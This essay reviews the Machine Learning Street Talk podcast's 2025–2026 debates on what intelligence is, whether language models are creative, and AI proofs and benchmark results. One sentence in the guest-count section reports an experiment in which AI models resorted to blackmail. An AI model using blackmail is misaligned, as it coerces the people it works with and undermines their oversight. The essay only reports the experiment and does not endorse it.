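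A language model that makes illegal chess moves can hand the position to a chess program, but only because somebody has already written one. Marcus and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much of the world's work is like chess in this respect, and how much of the rest AI systems can learn to do as they grow. Neither view implies that AI is safe, because a system that fails unpredictably can do harm well before it counts as general intelligence.

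### Bennett and what intelligence is

Later that August the show released an interview with Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist who wrote the paper "What the F*** is Artificial Intelligence". He favoured the researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as "adaptation with limited resources". He used it to argue against the belief that larger models and more data are enough for intelligence, because living things adapt with very little data and few other resources.

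Bennett also objects to what he calls computational dualism, the idea that intelligence is a piece of software which happens to run on some hardware. In AI Rebels' *What is Intelligence?*, an interview on another podcast, he insisted that the two are inseparable. (The notes there call his theory "inactive cognition", surely a slip for "enactive".)

A well-known definition of machine intelligence, which Bennett also discussed on MLST, helps to explain the complaint. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent $\pi$ by how well it does across all computable environments:

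$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If switching machines makes an environment's shortest program 20 bits longer, the weight of that environment falls by a factor of about a million. Two people who choose different machines can thus disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent, and the formula provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

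That is a good objection to treating superintelligence as a single quantity that software could have in any setting. It is a weaker argument that AI is safe, because people and AI systems share an environment, and a machine could outperform us there without being "objectively" smarter.

Wang's definition has a similar limit. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, told MLST in July 2025 that intelligence means doing more with less, and that language models do less with more. If a model needs a thousand times more data than a chemist to learn how to make a poison, it is far less intelligent than the chemist by this definition, but the poison works just as well. Efficiency does matter to forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive, since a wasteful method may run out of data or money, but it doesn't determine whether those systems would be dangerous.

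Krakauer worried instead that people would hand their thinking to AI because thinking takes effort, and that their minds would weaken like unused muscles, which could happen even if the AI isn't intelligent.

The conversation with Bennett covered several subjects from Scarfe's essay, including embodiment and active inference. It also covered mortal computation, Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that cannot outlive its hardware. Karl Friston raised the same idea when Scarfe and Keith Duggar interviewed him in September 2025, and doubted that today's computers could be conscious.

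Despite his interest in such doubts, Scarfe called Genie 3, which turns a text description into a world the user can move around in, the most mind-blowing technology he had ever seen when he visited Google DeepMind that August. In an earlier Machine Learning Street Talk episode on new OpenAI models, whose notes credit the analysis to both hosts, Scarfe and Duggar had also questioned claims about reasoning. They stressed the need for human oversight, as safety researchers do, though people who think a model is weak want oversight for different reasons than those who fear it is too strong.

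### A count of the guests

MLST released 20 episodes between 24 June and 13 December 2025. The 18 that weren't sponsored had 21 different guests. The table below puts each guest in one group, based on the main argument in the show notes. Guests in the "for" group argued that AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Those in the "against" group argued that such fears are mistaken or shouldn't slow progress. The third group made a claim about what intelligence or understanding is, or whether current AI has it.

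| Main argument | Number | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| For existential risk | 2 | Hendrycks, Kokotajlo |
| Against it | 1 | Verdon |
| The nature of intelligence | 12 | Agüera y Arcas, Bennett, Berman, Darlow, Friston, Jones, Krakauer, Kumar, Ma, Marcus, Moore, Stanley |
| Something else | 6 | Domingos, Fruchter, Kempes, Parker-Holder, Shumailov, Wilson |

A few of these episodes could be classified differently. Pedro Domingos came on to present a programming language but also argued that deep learning is bad at logic, and Chris Kempes spoke about the nature of life. Still, no reasonable classification would make risk the main subject. Risk also came up in the excluded episodes. In one paid for by Prolific, a company that supplies human testers, the guests spent about 12 minutes on an experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

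The balance of guests fits Scarfe's interests, but it is also partly because the show filmed Bennett, Krakauer and Cristopher Moore at a single summer school on diverse kinds of intelligence. Choosing to go there is also a sign of interest. The choice of guests doesn't show that Scarfe agreed with them, and the same is true of Cremer and Krawczuk in 2023.

The show also hosted people who fear AI. Machine Learning Street Talk's full episode list includes three more such guests in 2025, with Yoshua Bengio in January, on making AI safe by designing agency out of it, and Leahy and Gabriel Alfour in March. Scarfe and Foster had firmly disputed Bengio's case for existential risk after the Munk Debate. The four episodes with these five advocates of caution last over seven hours in total. The longest of the 100 episodes from October 2024 to November 2026, at more than four hours, is a conversation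 about existential risk between Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the scientist Stephen Wolfram.

Some viewers who worry about AI still thought the sceptics deserved a tougher answer. In Doom Debates' *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk* (2024), host Liron Shapira spent three hours responding to an MLST interview with Kambhampati, a computer scientist who denies that language models can truly reason. Shapira was responding to Kambhampati's claims, not to Scarfe's questions. But the length of his response suggests a weakness of long interviews with a single guest, where the host has to supply any opposition. The debates with Leahy and Marcus worked better in this respect because each speaker had an opponent in the room.

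MLST's publicity is easier to fault. The show promises AI "with the hype surgically removed", but it advertised the debate between Marcus, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks as "explosive" and suggested that the people building AGI "might be the biggest threat of all".

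## The essay on creativity and the AI results of 2026

In January 2026 Scarfe published a long essay, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, with Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham. Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue that current AI systems lack the understanding that genuine creativity requires. They started from "completely different positions" and worked on the essay for about two years, so any given sentence may be more Budd's than Scarfe's.

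Budd and Scarfe write almost nothing about extinction. But many arguments for existential risk assume that an AI could invent things its makers never thought of, including better AI, with little human help. If the essay is right, today's systems are a long way from doing that.

### Reasoning, creativity and understanding

Budd and Scarfe begin with François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A calculator, for example, multiplies perfectly but never acquires a skill. Budd and Scarfe call it strong reasoning when a person devises a new method on the spot to solve an unfamiliar problem. Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and effective, so strong reasoning requires creativity.

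The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley considers exploring interesting things for their own sake central to intelligence, whereas Chollet treats it as something beyond intelligence. Stanley thinks an intelligent system must explore in this way because the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site.

Some theorists also require a creator to have intended the result. Budd and Scarfe disagree and give the example of Percy Spencer, an engineer whose chocolate bar melted in his pocket in 1945 while he stood near a radar set. Spencer wasn't trying to invent the microwave oven, but he knew enough to see what the accident meant.

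They do require phylogenetic understanding, their term for grasping how an idea was built, and so how to extend it. A forger may copy the Mona Lisa perfectly and still be hopeless at painting a new portrait. They argue that a system with such shallow understanding can only recombine existing ideas. Someone who understands a whole field can find new possibilities within it, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called exploratory creativity. The deepest understanding lets a person change the field's basic rules, as Einstein did when he stopped treating gravity as a force.

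Dropping intention is hard to reconcile with Scarfe's earlier essay on agency, in which he thought intelligence and goals were probably entangled. He and Budd now write that the two are tightly coupled in living things but that artificial intelligence "need not be agentic". This brings him closer to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main example comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley launched in 2007. A user started with an image, looked at several mutated "children" and picked one to breed from. Users could publish their images, and others could continue breeding from them. A small neural network drew each image, and Stanley's algorithm changed the network a little with every generation.

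One line of descent ended in a picture of a skull. When researchers changed single parameters in the network that drew it, they found one that opened and closed the mouth and another that made an eye wink. Stanley and his colleagues then trained the same kind of network to draw the finished skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting all the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. The second network drew almost the same picture, but its internal structure was "fractured and entangled", and it had no parameters that controlled individual features so neatly.

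Stanley explains that the users had not been looking for a skull. One of them chose a symmetrical shape because it was appealing. The network then had symmetry built in, and later users explored variations that kept it.

Budd and Scarfe concede that the comparison "wasn't exactly fair", because a network that only has to draw one image can memorise it and doesn't need a general representation of a mouth. They add that diffusion models, which are image generators trained on more pictures than they can memorise, do develop interesting internal structure. They still consider Picbreeder's structure far richer.

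This concession weakens the example more than they allow. A language model also learns from more text than it can store, so in this respect it resembles the diffusion model more than the second skull network. Jeremy Howard, a pioneer of training language models, made a similar point when he spoke to Scarfe in March 2026 in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*. He argued that to predict the name that follows a mention of the American president in 1956, a model needs to represent that there are presidents, and therefore leaders and groups of people. Scarfe replied that models know such things only superficially, through a mass of statistical relationships, although he called their ability to generalise "miraculous". The skulls prove that a good output can hide a poor internal structure, but researchers have to look inside language models to find out how often that happens in them.

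### How much language models recombine

Kambhampati, whose doubts about reasoning Shapira had disputed, calls language models "N-gram models on steroids". An N-gram model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by looking up which one most often followed the previous $N-1$ tokens. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind compared just under 400 such simple rules with real language models. At least one rule matched the prediction of a 160-million-parameter model 78% of the time on simple children's stories, and that of a 1.4-billion-parameter model 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

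Budd and Scarfe write that the rules *describe* most of the predictions but don't explain them, because the result doesn't show how the model selects the right rule for each context. They compare it to a writing game in which a list of 400 rules suggests the next word and you may ignore the list only a fifth of the time, yet you could still write a good story. It is also easier to match a prediction with one of 400 rules than with a rule chosen in advance, and both models were tiny.

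A language model also couldn't be a giant lookup table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of just five tokens, far more than any model has parameters. A model has to compress its training text, and Kambhampati accepts that compression produces some generalisation. Budd and Scarfe think it produces only recombination. They point out that a model that fitted its training objective perfectly would reproduce its training data, so a real model's originality is a kind of accident, like the mistakes you would make writing out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory.

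The analogy is funny but unfair. A student who can't memorise every worked example in a textbook has to learn the method, and we don't call her grasp of it an accident.

Their better evidence is the Creativity Index, which measures how easily a text can be pieced together from snippets found on the web. Professional writers scored consistently higher than the models, and training models on human feedback lowered their scores. But the index measures the originality of wording, so it wouldn't capture the originality of a new theorem stated in conventional prose.

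Budd and Scarfe also considered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Such models had won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but an analyst at Epoch AI judged that the one problem they failed was the only one requiring real creativity. Melanie Mitchell, the debater Scarfe and David Foster had preferred in 2023, tested four reasoning models on simple ARC-like puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. The best model solved 77.7% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%, but more of the models' correct answers than of people's relied on an unintended rule. That is good evidence of shallow understanding in those four models, though Budd and Scarfe allowed that newer ones might do better.

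### Critics, verifiers and AlphaZero

Language models do better with outside help. In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan, and an external critic checks it and sends any faults back to the model until the critic finds none. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs and ran them to see which solved a puzzle's examples. He scored 50% on the public version of the first ARC test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly improves programs in a similar way, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, beating the record of 49 set in 1969.

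Budd and Scarfe count AlphaEvolve's results as profound new mathematics. This is a marked change for Scarfe, who two years earlier had dismissed the idea that search on top of a language model could create knowledge. He told Howard that models are not creative on their own but become so when people add constraints through "supervision", "critics" or "verifiers". Howard partly disagreed. He thought that models were already good at one kind of creativity, combining things they remember, and that nobody knows how far this can go when the material is most of human knowledge. But he agreed that they fail outside their training data, and said he often saw a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid".

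Budd and Scarfe rank AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, above language models. They credit it with exploratory creativity because it had no human games to copy and built its own history of ideas. But it can't play a game with one changed rule without retraining, whereas Magnus Carlsen could adapt at once. Such programs also have blind spots within the games they know. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, 97% of the time by luring it into blunders, although the opponent played Go badly. After KataGo's developers trained it against such tricks, new ones still worked 17.5% of the time.

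### The supervisor illusion

Scarfe had already written in the essay on agency that experts steer a language model and filter out its mistakes. He and Budd now use the term "supervisor illusion" for the error of crediting the AI with what the expert supplied. They criticize Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who cited top engineers who delegate nearly all their coding to AI. They reply that this works because of the engineers' expertise. Less experienced programmers who try to work as fast take on "understanding debt", code that runs but that nobody can fix when it breaks.

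They accept that AI lets beginners do better than before, but say that the best result it can reach still depends on the person supervising it. Anecdotes from either side about excellent engineers can't settle this, but researchers could test it by giving the same model to experts and novices and comparing the gap between them with and without its help.

Budd and Scarfe also doubt that raw intelligence can replace knowledge of a subject. They write that a superintelligence without such knowledge would be like monkeys at typewriters, "just faster at trying random paths". Their own account of AlphaZero counts against this, because AlphaZero started with only the rules and acquired its knowledge through practice, learning from each game which moves had worked.

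It could play millions of games quickly, but a machine can't do the same with clinical trials. The doubt is therefore a reasonable objection to stories in which an AI masters biology or engineering overnight by thinking hard. It is less reassuring about software, where experiments are fast, or about a system that has already read most of what biologists have published.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

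In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that if P ≠ NP, as most experts assume, no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles where nearly all the constraints can hold together from those where almost none can. It follows that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can even slightly beat the standard approximations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

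The next month a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the startup's research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

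These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only rearrange what they have seen. Budd and Scarfe had quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that reasoning models had so far taught mathematicians nothing profound, which was a fair summary in January but out of date by October.

Budd and Scarfe could answer that both proofs come from the kind of system they praised, a model plus a verifier. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a proof assistant. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite a proof as code and Lean verifies it. Budd and Scarfe would therefore expect AI to do well in mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

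But a verifier doesn't explain much about where a new idea came from. Lean can reject a faulty step, but it doesn't suggest which construction to try. Budd and Scarfe wrote that a critic with a rich representation of the task could give meaning to a model's output, and Lean has no representation of what makes an approach to the Unique Games Conjecture promising. An expert supervisor doesn't explain the idea well either, since no expert had the missing construction to steer the model towards. Although people chose the problem and built the system, the claim that a supervisor limits what AI can do looks wrong here.

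A more modest defence is that both proofs are exploratory creativity, meaning discoveries within the existing rules of mathematics. This may well be true, but it would still mean that systems built on language models had reached the level that Budd and Scarfe granted to AlphaZero, and in a much larger field than chess. The proofs weaken their doubt about raw intelligence less, because these models had learned a great deal of mathematics before they attempted them.

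### Unfamiliar games and easy questions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, puts a player into a simple video game without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that when the test launched that month, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored below 1%.

Scarfe discussed the test in a July episode of Machine Learning Street Talk with Tufa Labs, a team that then led the test's leaderboard and also sponsored the show. In the episode notes, the show described the games as easy for humans and said that they break LLMs. It also summarised Scarfe's argument that LLMs reach right answers through fractured representations, which amounts to "performance, not competence".

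By November, models no longer failed at the games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The gap of nearly 30 points fits the claim that much of a model's success depends on what people build around it. But a system that fails whenever it has nothing similar to copy should score far below 70.3%.

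A sceptic can argue that the games were no longer really unfamiliar, because developers had eight months to train on games of this sort. That may be right, but people can raise the same objection to any test that a model passes. Budd and Scarfe know this problem and cite Pamela McCorduck, who described the habit of deciding that whatever AI has just achieved wasn't real intelligence. To avoid that habit, Scarfe would have to say in advance which result would count as competence.

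One candidate is consistency, since someone who understands a question should be able to answer a slightly different version. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, all built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

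This may be the brittleness that Budd and Scarfe describe, but random slips could produce the same drop. A test-taker who understands everything but makes a careless mistake on 3% of attempts would get the same question right five times in a row with probability $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. To tell carelessness from shallow understanding, we would need to know whether the failures cluster on particular rewordings. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and many of those mistakes may have more to do with seeing than with reasoning. For someone who wants to rely on an AI without checking its work, the reason for the mistakes matters less than how often they happen.

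### Proofs and the people who understand them

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong* (2026), Scarfe said that a book by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta was probably the biggest influence on his thinking in 2025. Chirimuuta argues that scientists simplify the brain because human minds are limited, and that a useful simplification doesn't prove that nature itself is simple. She suspected Chollet of believing that nature is simple, because he thinks the world's complexity comes from a few repeated patterns. Scarfe defended Chollet "a little bit", saying that he didn't think Chollet was making a claim about ultimate reality.

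The same episode included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. He distinguished between predicting a result, controlling it and understanding it. Understanding, he said, means having a set of facts small enough to fit on an index card. A proof can be correct without giving anyone that kind of understanding. In June Scarfe repeatedly asked the chip researcher Thomas Ahle how anyone can know that an AI's design or proof is right when nobody has read it.

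On 30 September, a week before the Unique Games proof, the show released "Who Checks a Proof No Human Can Read?", an interview with Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean. Lean is a good way to check that such a proof is correct, but it doesn't give people an understanding of the proof. In the case of the quantum conjecture, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

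De Moura told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician using Lean is almost like "a program manager who sets the architecture". Zhengyao Jiang of Weco AI, whose episode came out four days before de Moura's, described AI research in much the same way. In a conference talk, *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*, Jiang (2026) said that his company had automated the search and that the human "moved up the stack, not out of it". He thought the judgement needed to design good abstractions and tests was becoming more valuable.

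These are the guests' views, and Jiang has a product to promote. Still, the guests describe the partnership that Budd and Scarfe recommended in January, in which people supply the understanding and a "nose for the interesting" while machines search. In late October, after the Unique Games proof, the show released an interview with the journalist Kevin Hartnett titled "Mathematics Just Changed Forever". The show often uses dramatic titles, so this one is weak evidence that Scarfe had changed his mind about the essay. The autumn's proofs don't test whether people are needed to supply the "nose for the interesting", because people had posed both conjectures many years before a machine proved them.
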